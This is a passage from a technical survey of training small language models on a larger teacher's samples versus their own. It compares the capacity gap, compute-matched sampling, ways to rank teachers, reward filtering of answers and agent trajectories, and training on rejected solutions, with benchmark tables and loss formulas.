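| Training of the 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its own samples | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
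| Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Training on the teacher's samples gave higher scores on all four benchmarks. The gap was smallest on MATH-500, a subset of MATH on which both students scored close to the maximum. AIME 2024, a maths competition, has only 30 problems, but the 25.6-point lead there still amounts to about eight of them.

This is a strong result for teacher samples, but it compares two complete training recipes. The self-trained student used reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek did not run the direct control of fine-tuning a 32B model on its own correct answers. The teacher-trained student also had 200,000 examples outside reasoning. Its dataset depended on a very large teacher that had itself been through reinforcement learning, so although training the student took little computation, most of the total was spent before that training began.

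### A 235B teacher and a 4B student on hard programming problems

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) did include the direct control. It tested whether a student's own samples could match a teacher's if the student had to try different approaches. The main student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the teacher was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The experiment used programming problems near the limit of the student's ability. These were 1,833 problems from a set called Cobalt, each of which the student had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. Each model wrote four programs per problem, and the trainer kept those that passed the tests.

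In ordinary repeated sampling, which RAFT uses, the model gets the same prompt four times. The student wrote only 44 correct programs this way in 7,332 attempts. Gurung and colleagues compared this with two methods that plan first. In verbalized sampling, the model lists several approaches to the problem and estimates a probability for each. In Groot, their own method, it draws a tree of the decisions a solver would face and picks different paths through it. With either method, the model then writes one program per approach, following the approach as a hidden instruction. The trainer pairs each program with the original prompt, much as Dong and colleagues suggested for RAFT with longer prompts. From the same number of solution attempts, the student wrote 194 correct programs with verbalized sampling and 220 with Groot.

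The table shows how the trained students did on hard problems from two other benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and OJBench. The figures are the percentage of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64), averaged over both benchmarks. The last two columns show the same experiment with Nvidia's Nemotron models, a 4B student and a 120B teacher. Each student has its own set of hard problems, so the Qwen and Nemotron scores are not comparable.

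| Sampling method | Qwen, own samples | Qwen, teacher samples | Nemotron, own samples | Nemotron, teacher samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 5.8 | 13.4 | 8.8 | 13.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 22.8 | 17.7 | 20.8 | 27.4 |
| Groot | 20.1 | 17.8 | 19.9 | 25.7 |

With repeated sampling, the teacher's programs were much better training data for both students than their own. This comparison is the closest to off-policy RAFT, and the amount of data doesn't explain the result. When the Qwen student drew 64 samples per problem, it had 749 correct programs of its own to learn from but reached only 6.5%. Under the same limit on answer length, it reached 12.4% when trained on four teacher samples per problem.

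Training on the student's own samples worked even better when the student had to vary its approach. Gurung and colleagues conclude that sampling from the student is better than sampling from a larger teacher. That holds for the Qwen students in this table, but the Nemotron students did best with a teacher that also varied its approach, which added 5.8 points with Groot and 6.6 with verbalized sampling. Gurung and colleagues suggest this may be because the two Nemotron models reason more alike than the two Qwen models do, but they didn't measure this similarity.

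Answer length probably accounts for part of the Qwen result. The 235B teacher writes long reasoning, and students that imitate it often hit the length limit before they finish. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the Groot student trained on teacher samples hit the limit on 32.4% of its answers to Cobalt training problems, compared with 15.4% for the one trained on its own samples. Doubling the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens cut the teacher's deficit with Groot from 4.3 points to 2.3. With verbalized sampling, the deficit fell only from 5.7 points to 5.1, so length doesn't fully explain the deficit there.

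The teacher's samples were also more competitive on problems like those in the training data. On hard Cobalt test problems, a Qwen student trained on the teacher's repeated samples reached a pass@64 of 39.3%, close to the 39.5% and 40.3% of the two students trained on their own varied samples. Training on its own samples gave the student a clear lead only on the two benchmarks that it hadn't trained on.

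Most users ask for only one answer, and the effects on first-attempt accuracy are much smaller than those at 64 attempts. On the full LiveCodeBench and OJBench test sets, which include easy problems, training on the teacher's samples instead of its own repeated samples let the Qwen student solve more problems within 64 attempts (38.4% versus 34.2%) but slightly fewer on the first attempt (20.3% versus 21.5%). Verbalized sampling from the student gave the highest first-attempt accuracy of the group, 22.6%.

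The same experiments allow a rough check on DeepSeek's comparison. Gurung and colleagues also trained the original Qwen student with reinforcement learning on its own samples. On the hard problems from the two outside benchmarks, it reached a pass@64 of 11.4% and solved 0.8% on the first attempt. Fine-tuning on four teacher samples per problem gave a pass@64 of 12.4% and a first-attempt rate of 0.6% under the same length limit. This small set of teacher samples did about as well as reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek found a large lead for teacher samples when it used 800,000 examples. Gurung and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning after training on the teacher's samples, a combination that many developers now use.

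### Agent tasks

An agent repeatedly reasons about what to do, calls a tool such as a command line or a file editor, and reads the result. The record of one attempt, called a trajectory, can include hundreds of tool calls, and a verifier usually checks only the final state. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) applied teacher sampling to software tasks that take hours.

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from changes developers had made to public GitHub repositories. The agent gets the repository as it was just before a change and has to implement the new feature. It must pass the tests that came with the change without breaking the existing ones. Half of the tasks came from changes with more than 1,000 new lines of code. To make some tasks even longer, they joined five of them into one.

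The teacher was Kimi K3, a far stronger model, and the student was Qwen3.5-9B. Kimi K3 worked through the tasks in three different harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools. It produced 14,159 successful trajectories in Claude Code, 13,583 in Codex and 13,078 in OpenClaw. The sampling stage had 53,000 tasks, so if Kimi K3 tried each of them once per harness, it succeeded about a quarter of the time. The student trained on all 40,820 successes, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, and then went through reinforcement learning on 8,000 tasks. The table gives benchmark scores, all in Claude Code:

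| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B before training | After both stages | Kimi K3 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 43.8 | 77.5 | 86.2 | 79% |
| NL2Repo | 17.9 | 34.7 | 48.9 | 54% |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 27.3 | 57.2 | 86.4 | 51% |
| FrontierSWE | 10.2 | 26.4 | 79.8 | 23% |
| SWE-Marathon | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 | 23% |

These are large gains for a 9B model. After training, it beat Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model with three times as many parameters, on all five benchmarks. But the 9B model came much closer to its teacher on SWE-Bench Verified, which mostly asks for fixes to reported issues, than on FrontierSWE and SWE-Marathon, which have some of the hardest and longest tasks.

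Exposure mismatch may partly explain the smaller gains. The trained student took an average of 105 steps on Terminal Bench tasks and 426 on FrontierSWE tasks. If it had a 1% chance of leaving the teacher's path at each step, it would leave that path in 65% of 105-step runs and nearly 99% of 426-step runs. In agent tasks the environment responds to each mistake, so the student may face situations that no successful teacher trajectory contained, such as a broken build or a missing file. Reinforcement learning gives the student practice in such situations. The gains could also be smaller simply because these tasks are difficult for a 9B model.

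Using several harnesses helped a little. Zhang and colleagues compared a plain version of their pipeline with one that used teacher trajectories from all three harnesses. The score rose from 22.7 to 24.1 on FrontierSWE and from 51.3 to 53.7 on Terminal Bench 2.0. FrontierSWE has only 17 problems, so its 1.4-point gain could easily be chance.

The comparisons don't include a student trained on its own successful trajectories. Such a student might have had too few successes to learn from on the hardest tasks, since Qwen3.5-9B scored zero on SWE-Marathon. But the model already scored 43.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, and a fifth of the original task collection came from changes of only 100 to 200 lines, so it could presumably have solved some of those. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the student's scores between the two training stages, so the gains in the table can't be divided between teacher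 samples and reinforcement learning.

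## When a stronger model is the better source of samples

Several studies have found that a small student can learn less from a much stronger teacher than from a weaker one, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. The strongest model available may therefore not be the best teacher. Researchers disagree about how often the effect occurs in practice, and the answer also depends on whether teachers are compared using the same number of samples or the same amount of compute to produce them.

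### Evidence that small students learn less from strong teachers

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to MATH problems. One comparison varied the teacher's size, using Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-3B. Another varied the length of the reasoning, using long solutions with backtracking and alternative approaches from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B. Each teacher wrote only one solution per problem, so there was no ranking of samples. Each comparison used only problems that both teachers had solved.

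The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, in per cent:

| Student | Large teacher | Small teacher | Long reasoning | Short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.7 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9 | 49.9 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.5 | 53.0 | 73.0 | 59.3 |
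| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6 | 25.1 | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.6 | 53.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short reasoning, and those with 7 billion or more did better with long reasoning. Students began to do better with larger teachers than with smaller ones at a lower parameter count, between 1.5 and 3 billion for Qwen and between 1 and 3 billion for Llama.

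The result for reasoning length is more convincing than the one for teacher size. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 7 to 11 points lower with long reasoning than with short on four of the five benchmarks, and scored zero with either teacher on the fifth, AIME 2024. The effect of teacher size on small students is much weaker. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 3.5 points lower with the larger teacher, but most of that gap comes from AMC 2023, where it solved five fewer of the 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the gap averages 1.3 points. Li and colleagues also tried two other pairs of teachers, one from the Gemma 2 family and one from Llama 3.1. Across the five students with up to 3B parameters, the smaller teacher gave the better score in seven of ten comparisons, six of them by less than a point.

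Two cells in the table are self-training. Qwen2.5-3B is both the small teacher and one of the students, and it scored about the same after training on its own solutions (39.4%) as on those of the 72B teacher (39.7%), which is 24 times its size. Qwen2.5-32B also wrote the short solutions it trained on, and it reached 59.3% with them, compared with 73.0% with QwQ's long solutions. The 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen students are all larger than the small teacher, so it is unsurprising that they scored higher with the 72B teacher's solutions.

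Training on long reasoning may fail in small students partly because they cannot finish it. Qwen2.5-3B wrote an average of 3,385 tokens per answer after training on QwQ's long solutions, compared with 576 after training on short ones, and in one example it kept repeating itself without stopping. Longer answers also give the student more chances to diverge from what the teacher would write. When Li and colleagues looked for the tokens whose ranking in the student's predictions had changed most, they found mainly stylistic words, such as "wait" and "but", which suggests that the student learns a reasoning model's style more readily than its reasoning.

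Domain knowledge matters as well as size. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical training, lost much less from long reasoning and gained more from the large teacher than the general 1.5B model did. Base models showed larger gaps than their instruction-tuned versions.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose mixing the data, with one hard solution for every four easy ones. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9% after training on a mix of long and short solutions, better than after training on either kind alone. It scored 45.8% after training on a mix of solutions from the large and small teachers, about 6 points better than with either teacher alone.

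These student models trained on roughly 5,000 solutions, but DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train its small models. A 1.5B model that can't learn long reasoning from 5,000 solutions might still learn it from many more.

### The same experiment with a baseline

The table above compares students only after training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the Qwen runs with the published code and data and also tested each student before training. In most configurations, training made the student worse whichever teacher wrote the solutions, so comparing teachers in those cases shows only which one harmed the student less.

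Kajitsuka and colleagues do not establish the cause. The students were instruction-tuned models already good at maths, and imitating a few thousand solutions may have overwritten some of that skill. Runs with fewer updates did less harm, which fits this explanation. The team did not repeat the test on base models, which have more to learn and showed the larger gaps.

The difference in the number of updates also casts doubt on mixing as a remedy. The mixed-data runs used batches ten times as large as the other runs, so they made a tenth as many updates over the same amount of data. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used the large batch size for every method, unmixed data from the large teacher did as well as the mix or better. They ran this check on a 7B student, while the main mixing results were for 3B students, so mixing might still help smaller students.

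They also object to keeping only the problems that both teachers solved. This is a sensible way to isolate the quality of the reasoning, but it removes much of the stronger teacher's advantage. A developer would train on everything the stronger teacher got right, including problems the weaker one couldn't solve.

### Fifteen tasks where training helps

For a fairer test, Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks on which small students had plenty to learn. They chose 15 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On each one, the teachers' average accuracy was more than 30 percentage points higher than the students' when both had a few worked examples in the prompt. The tasks include sorting words alphabetically, closing a sequence of brackets (called Dyck Languages) and following who holds which object after a series of swaps. Most tasks had 150 training and 100 test questions.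 Each student trained on all of its teacher's correct solutions.

The teachers compared were Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B for size, and Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview for reasoning length. The figures below are averages of the published scores for the 15 tasks, in per cent. The scores before training cover all the questions in each task, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest.

| Student | Before training | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
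|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Every student improved a lot with every teacher. Long reasoning is no longer a disadvantage, even for the smallest student. But a capacity gap in teacher size remains for the 0.5B student, where the 14B teacher leads by 4.4 points. For students of 1.5B and above, the 72B teacher leads by about 2 points.

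The task-by-task results from Kajitsuka and colleagues are less favourable to strong teachers than their conclusion that the capacity gap "does not consistently dominate" suggests. They counted a task as showing a gap if the weaker teacher did better with the smallest students but lost its lead as the students grew. When they compared teacher sizes, training reliably helped on 11 of the 15 tasks, and eight of those showed a gap. For example, the 0.5B student correctly tracked objects swapped among three people 95% of the time after learning from the 14B model, and 69% after learning from the 72B model. It also did better with the 14B teacher at working out from a schedule when something happened (78% against 62%) and at classifying translation errors (49% against 34%). When they compared reasoning lengths, only two of ten tasks showed a gap.

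Some of the eight gaps are very small. On word sorting, the 0.5B student got 18 of 100 questions right with the 14B teacher and 15 with the 72B teacher. Most results come from a single training run, and repeated runs often differed by several points. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran four tasks with three random seeds and found no reliable capacity gap, but they had picked those four because the first runs had shown no clear gap or no reliable benefit from training. We therefore can't judge from the rerun whether the eight gaps were real. With Gemma 2 teachers of 9B and 27B, a gap appeared on one of five tasks.

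### More correct examples

The stronger teacher helped most on tasks where it solved many more problems than the weaker one. On the bracket task, the 72B teacher solved 90 training questions and the 14B teacher solved 49. The 1.5B student averaged 49.7% over three runs with the 72B teacher and 13.0% with the 14B teacher, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Much of that advantage came from having more training samples. When Kajitsuka and colleagues kept only the questions that both teachers had solved, the average gap between the two teachers' students fell from 18.5 points to 3.25 on the bracket task and from 5 points to 1.75 on word sorting. The teacher's accuracy mattered more here than its style of reasoning. QwQ's students did worse than the short-reasoning model's students on the bracket task, where QwQ was the less accurate teacher, and better on word sorting, where it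 was more accurate.

Across all 15 tasks, the filter removed 12.7% of the large teacher's examples and 4.8% of the small teacher's. Averaged over the four student sizes, the 72B teacher led by 0.5 points without the filter and trailed by 1.4 with it. For the 0.5B student, however, the small teacher led by about the same amount with the filter (4.3 points) as without it (4.4), so the filter did not create the capacity gap in the smallest student.

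Kajitsuka and colleagues advise developers to prefer the stronger teacher if training beats the baseline and the teachers differ widely. The evidence for this rule is thin. It comes mainly from brackets and word sorting, the only tasks on which one teacher supplied at least 1.3 times as many correct examples as the other. The rule seems a reasonable default for students of 1.5B parameters or more, but a mid-sized teacher is worth trying for a 0.5B student.

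### Chat and instruction following

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so a stronger teacher's samples can be better written but can't solve more of the requests. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and fine-tuned five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers. They had GPT models compare the fine-tuned models' answers with GPT-4's on two chat benchmarks, and averaged the two win rates.

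The larger teacher in a model family often produced the worse student. Gemma-2-9B was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27B for almost every student, Llama-3.1-70B was better than Llama-3.1-405B, and Qwen2.5-7B was better than Qwen2.5-32B. Yet reward models generally scored the larger models' answers higher. Xu and colleagues call this the Larger Models' Paradox and attribute it to poor compatibility between teacher and student. They compare the larger models' answers to a college textbook used in a primary school.

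Students also did relatively well with teachers from their own family. Gemma-2-2B learned most from its own instruction-tuned version, ahead of every larger teacher. Developers can't use that result directly, because those who have the tuned version don't need to train it again, but it fits the finding from safety training that text close to the student's own can be better training data than text from a larger model.

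In a separate test on a mixed set of instructions, a 4B Llama student had a win rate of 16.2% after training on answers from Qwen2.5-72B, 14.9% with Gemma-2-9B, 13.2% with Gemma-2-27B, 12.1% with Qwen2.5-7B and 5.7% with GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did poorly because its answers were shorter, which the judges liked less, so its result may reflect the judges' preferences more than the model's ability. Qwen2.5-72B was a better source than Qwen2.5-7B, so the paradox does not hold for every pair of models.

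It is also an exception to a strong trend, since teachers with better answers generally made better students. With the best of the three reward models that Xu and colleagues tried, ranking the teachers by the average reward of their answers gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how well their students did. Size was a poor guide to which of two related models would give better answers and make better students.

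### What a fixed budget buys

All these comparisons gave each teacher the same number of attempts, although a 72B model takes about five times as much computation to run as a 14B one. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) asked whether a larger or a smaller model makes better training data for the same amount of computation.

A model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ arithmetic operations to generate a token. If a solution has $W$ tokens, drawing $S$ solutions to each of $n$ problems costs

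$$n \times S \times W \times 2P$$

operations. If both models write solutions of the same length, setting their costs equal gives

$$S_{\text{small}} = \frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}}\, S_{\text{large}}$$

A 500-token solution takes 27 trillion operations with a 27B model and 9 trillion with a 9B model, so ten samples from the larger model take as much compute as 30 from the smaller if all are the same length. A reasoning model that writes six times as many tokens as an ordinary model of the same size uses at least six times as much compute per sample.

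Bansal and colleagues compared samples from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B at two budgets. At the low budget, they drew three samples per problem from the 9B model and one from the 27B model. At the high budget, they drew 30 and ten. They kept every solution with the right final answer. On MATH, the 9B model solved 11% more problems than the 27B model at the low budget and 6% more at the high budget. It also produced more distinct correct solutions per problem, by 86% at the low budget and 125% at the high budget. On GSM8K, its advantage in problems solved fell from 8% at the low budget to 1% at the high budget, because few problems were left unsolved.

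The smaller model's samples had more false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. On MATH, the rate was 7% higher for the 9B model. That figure comes from a human check of only 50 solutions per model, which is too few to measure such a difference well, but an automatic check of 500 solutions showed a similar trend.

Despite the extra false positives, the 9B model's data trained better students in nearly every case. The table shows how much higher a student scored with the 9B model's data than with the 27B model's, as a percentage of the lower score:

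| Student | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | about 0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

These gains are relative, so a 6% gain on a score of 30% would be less than two points. The gains are modest, but even the 27B model learned more from 30 of the 9B model's samples than from ten of its own. An automatic judge found about the same rate of false positives in students trained on the 9B model's data as in those trained on the 27B model's, so their reasoning was no worse.

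When Bansal and colleagues drew one sample per problem from each model, the 27B model's data was better than the weaker model's. They suggest that earlier studies favoured stronger teachers because those studies used equal numbers of samples from each model, as Singh and colleagues did in their PaLM 2 comparison.

RAFT would get only part of this benefit, because it keeps one answer per prompt. Bansal and colleagues also found that students did best when trained on all the correct solutions from 30 samples per problem, less well with one correct solution per problem from the same 30, and worst with a single sample per problem. Extra samples therefore help RAFT because they yield correct solutions to more problems, but RAFT discards the variety among solutions to the same problem.

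A comparison of two commercial models gave larger gains. In August 2024, a million output tokens cost \$10.50 from Gemini 1.5 Pro and \$0.30 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, so one Pro solution cost as much as 35 Flash solutions. Pro solved 61.1% of the MATH problems with one sample per problem, while Flash solved 81% with 35. Gemma-7B scored 31.6% higher (relative) when fine-tuned on the Flash data than on the Pro data. With five samples per problem, at about a seventh of the price of one Pro sample, Flash still solved 69% of the problems, and Gemma-7B scored 19.1% higher than with the Pro data.

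This test favors the cheaper model because Pro gets only one attempt per problem, which is its worst case. In the Gemma results, the cheaper model's advantage tends to shrink as budgets grow. Prices are also commercial decisions and may not reflect the amount of computation used. The calculation leaves out the cost of training the student, which is the same for either teacher only if the number of training steps is fixed, as it was here.

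The smaller model's advantage also depends on reliably filtering out wrong answers. When Bansal and colleagues worked without an answer key, either keeping every sample or using a language model as the judge, the 27B model's data did slightly better than the 9B model's. Flash's data still beat Pro's, and also did better on an instruction-following benchmark. For Gemma-7B and Gemma2-9B, though, five unfiltered Flash samples worked better than 35, presumably because the larger set included more wrong solutions.

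These results can be reconciled with those of Kajitsuka and colleagues, because in both, the better teacher was usually the one that solved more problems. The 72B model solved 60% of the bracket questions in one attempt, and the 14B model solved 33%. For the same computation, the 14B model could have made five attempts at each question, though Kajitsuka and colleagues did not test this. If all the questions were equally hard for it, five attempts would solve 86% of them. Some are much harder than others, so the true figure would be lower, but it might well match or exceed 60%.

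### Scores for ranking teachers before training

Fine-tuning a student on every candidate's samples is expensive, so it would help to rank the candidates from a small batch of text. A natural idea is to measure how probable the student finds each teacher's answers. Xu and colleagues tested this and several alternatives by comparing each predicted ranking with the order of the finished students. The table gives the rank correlation, averaged over the five students, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation:

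| Score | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Compatibility-adjusted reward | 0.89 |
| Average reward, Skywork 27B reward model | 0.87 |
| Instruction-following difficulty, from the student's probabilities | 0.84 |
| Average reward, Skywork 8B reward model | 0.80 |
| Average length of the answers | 0.59 |
| Average reward, ArmoRM 8B reward model | 0.57 |
| Student's perplexity on the answers | 0.43 |

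Perplexity alone was the worst of these, and for Qwen2.5-3B its correlation was close to zero. Xu and colleagues treat high perplexity as a mark of difficult and therefore valuable text, so a positive correlation implies that students tended to learn more from answers they found less probable, which seems to be the opposite of what compatibility predicts. A likely reason is that perplexity can be high both for answers that are better than anything the student would write and for answers that are merely written in an unfamiliar way. A teacher that gave the same dull reply to every prompt could also have very low perplexity.

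Instruction-following difficulty partly separates the two. It divides the student's perplexity on an answer, given the prompt, by its perplexity on the same answer without the prompt. An unfamiliar style raises both perplexities, so its effect largely cancels out. This score did almost as well as the best reward model, though it doesn't use one.

Compatibility-adjusted reward, which Xu and colleagues devised, combines reward and probability:

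$$\mathrm{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

$r$ is the average reward of a teacher's answers, $L$ is the student's average loss on them before training, and $\beta$, which is set to 3, controls how much the loss counts. Suppose one teacher's answers have an average reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.8. The scores are 2.50 and 2.65, so the second teacher ranks higher even though its answers have a lower average reward.

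The adjustment raised the correlation by only 0.02 over reward alone, and it made the prediction slightly worse for one of the five students. Changing the reward model moved the correlation much more, from 0.57 to 0.87. A developer already running RAFT has a reward model and can compute the average reward for each teacher without extra work, but should check the reward model against human judgements before relying on it to choose between teachers. These correlations come from chat data, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether the score works for mathematics or other complex reasoning.

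### What to measure first

The first thing to measure is how well the student already does the task with the prompt and worked examples it will have in practice, because training on a teacher's samples can lower its score. On an object-counting task, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82% before training and between 40% and 56% afterward, whichever of four teachers supplied the samples.

A developer should next check how well the candidate teachers do with the same prompt. The 30-point threshold that Kajitsuka and colleagues used for the gap between teacher and student is an easy guide to whether training will help. No task in the maths experiment reached it, and training did little good there. On three further tasks with gaps of 20 to 30 points, training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. But they averaged the gap over four students and four teachers, which hides differences between individual pairs. A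 task about a table of penguins passed the threshold even though the 7B student already scored 94.5% on it. A developer should instead measure the gap between the specific student and teacher they plan to use.

If there is room to improve and the task has a verifier, a few hundred prompts are enough for a rough count of how many each candidate model can solve on the same budget, with cheaper models getting more attempts. The candidates should include the student, since it may be the cheapest. Without a verifier, the average reward of the answers can replace the count.

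Candidates with similar results each need a short training run with the same batch size and number of updates. The comparison should also include the student before training.

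## What the reward filter adds and what it lets through

The scoring step determines which of the teacher's answers the student is trained on. How much this helps depends on how often the teacher makes mistakes and how well the score detects them.

### When the teacher is already strong

Suppose a verifier marks each answer right or wrong, and the teacher has the same chance of solving every problem. The table shows how much of the student's training data would be wrong without a filter, and how many problems would have at least one right answer among four samples.

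| Chance that one answer is right | Wrong answers without a filter | Problems with a right answer in four samples |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 25% | 75% | 68% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% |

The filter removes one answer in 20 from a teacher that is right 95% of the time, but three in four from one that is right 25% of the time, so it changes the second teacher's training data much more. Ranking by reward also helps only when a teacher's answers to the same prompt differ in quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of four answers averages about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 32 about two. When the answers are similar in quality, even two standard deviations is a small gain.

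In practice, a teacher model's success rate varies widely from problem to problem. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the DeepMath maths problems. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed on about 18%. A filter removes almost nothing from the first group and drops most problems in the second group altogether, so it chooses between right and wrong answers mainly on the remaining 42%.

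Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tried several ways to verify and filter strong teachers' answers in *OpenThoughts*, a study of how to build training data for reasoning models. None improved the student significantly, but sampling more answers to each question helped. Their final dataset of 1.2 million examples uses 16 answers per question and no answer filter.

With a strong teacher, RAFT may lose more by discarding all but one answer than it gains by choosing the best. Bansal and colleagues also got their best students by keeping every correct solution. Wrong answers may still have done harm in *OpenThoughts*, but keeping them also has benefits. A long solution with a wrong final answer can contain many good steps, and dropping it may remove a hard question from the dataset. Those benefits could offset the harm from a few wrong answers, but probably not when most of the answers are wrong.

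### Agent trajectories with and without a filter

Filtering made a much bigger difference in *daVinci-Agency* (2026), which used long programming tasks. The tasks came from chains of up to five related pull requests (proposed code changes) in nine GitHub repositories. GLM-4.6, a large open model, worked through each chain and carried its own changes from one stage to the next. It also scored each patch by comparing it with the one the developers had written. If a patch scored below 0.8 out of 1, the model got written feedback and up to three chances to revise it. The pipeline discarded attempts that still fell short.

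GLM-4.6 then trained on its own trajectories, with and without this filter:

| Benchmark | Before training | Unfiltered data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

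The average score was more than twice as high with the filter as without it, but nearly all of that difference is because unfiltered training made the model worse. Filtered training raised the average only 0.016 above its starting point, and the whole gain came from SciCode. SciCode scores move in steps of about 1/65, so the increase there is roughly seven problems. The average on the other four benchmarks fell slightly.

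Unfiltered training cut the model's SWE-bench score by 85%. The reason is not obvious, since a model's own unfiltered samples should teach it little on average. The wrong attempts may not be the only cause. Another dataset in *daVinci-Agency*, with 2,786 samples from single pull requests, also cut the SWE-bench score, to 0.166, which the paper attributes to the lack of connected tasks. The paper lists 1,181 queries for both runs in the filter test but doesn't report how many trajectories passed, so the two runs may also have differed in the amount of training.

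GLM-4.6 is a strong model, so the value of filtering depends on how hard the tasks are for the model that generates the samples. In the *Marathoner* experiment, even Kimi K3 apparently failed about three-quarters of the software tasks, so an unfiltered dataset from it would have been mostly failures.

The judge's task in *daVinci-Agency* was also easier than most, because the judge was given the real patch. A judge without a reference solution would probably accept more bad trajectories.

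### Training on the answers that the filter rejects

A filter that rejects three attempts in four also wastes most of the compute spent on sampling. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to recover some of it with a method called reinforcement distillation, using a public collection of DeepSeek-R1's maths solutions. The teacher had generated solutions to each problem until one was correct, so the collection also contained its earlier failures.

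The student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, first went through SFT on 78,000 correct solutions. It then trained on 53,000 pairs, each with a correct solution $y_w$ and a wrong one $y_l$ to the same problem, to minimise

$$L = -\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a solution, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly training lowers the probability of the wrong solution. At $\alpha = 0$ this is SFT on the correct solutions, averaged per token.

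The second stage raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 45.8% to 49.5%. The score rose from 80.4% to 83.1% on MATH-500 and from 21.9% to 28.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's 1.5B student averaged 48.6% after training on 800,000 examples, about six times as many. SFT on the correct solutions had levelled off after about five epochs, so extra training alone probably does not explain the gain.

The method can fail badly because training can keep lowering the probability of wrong solutions without limit, as Le Roux and colleagues warned. With poorly chosen learning rates, the probabilities of correct and wrong solutions collapsed together, and accuracy fell. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of a wrong solution also lowers that of correct ones that resemble it. An $\alpha$ below 1 slows this process, but the loss still has no lower bound. They trained for only one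 epoch in this stage, with a learning rate that fell to zero.

DPO has a similar tradeoff. Its $\beta$ setting controls how strongly training keeps the student close to its starting model. In runs with similar initial step sizes, the student reached about 80.9% on MATH-500 with $\beta = 0.001$ before training collapsed, while with $\beta = 0.1$ training stayed stable but the score peaked at about 78.3%.

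Deng and colleagues avoid this danger by leaving the SFT loss unchanged and putting the mistakes into the text. Their method, TrajFusion, joins wrong attempts and a correct solution into one training answer, with a short phrase after each wrong attempt to mark the error. The number of wrong attempts is

$$k = \min\big(k_{\max},\ \lfloor \alpha\, r\, u \rfloor\big)$$

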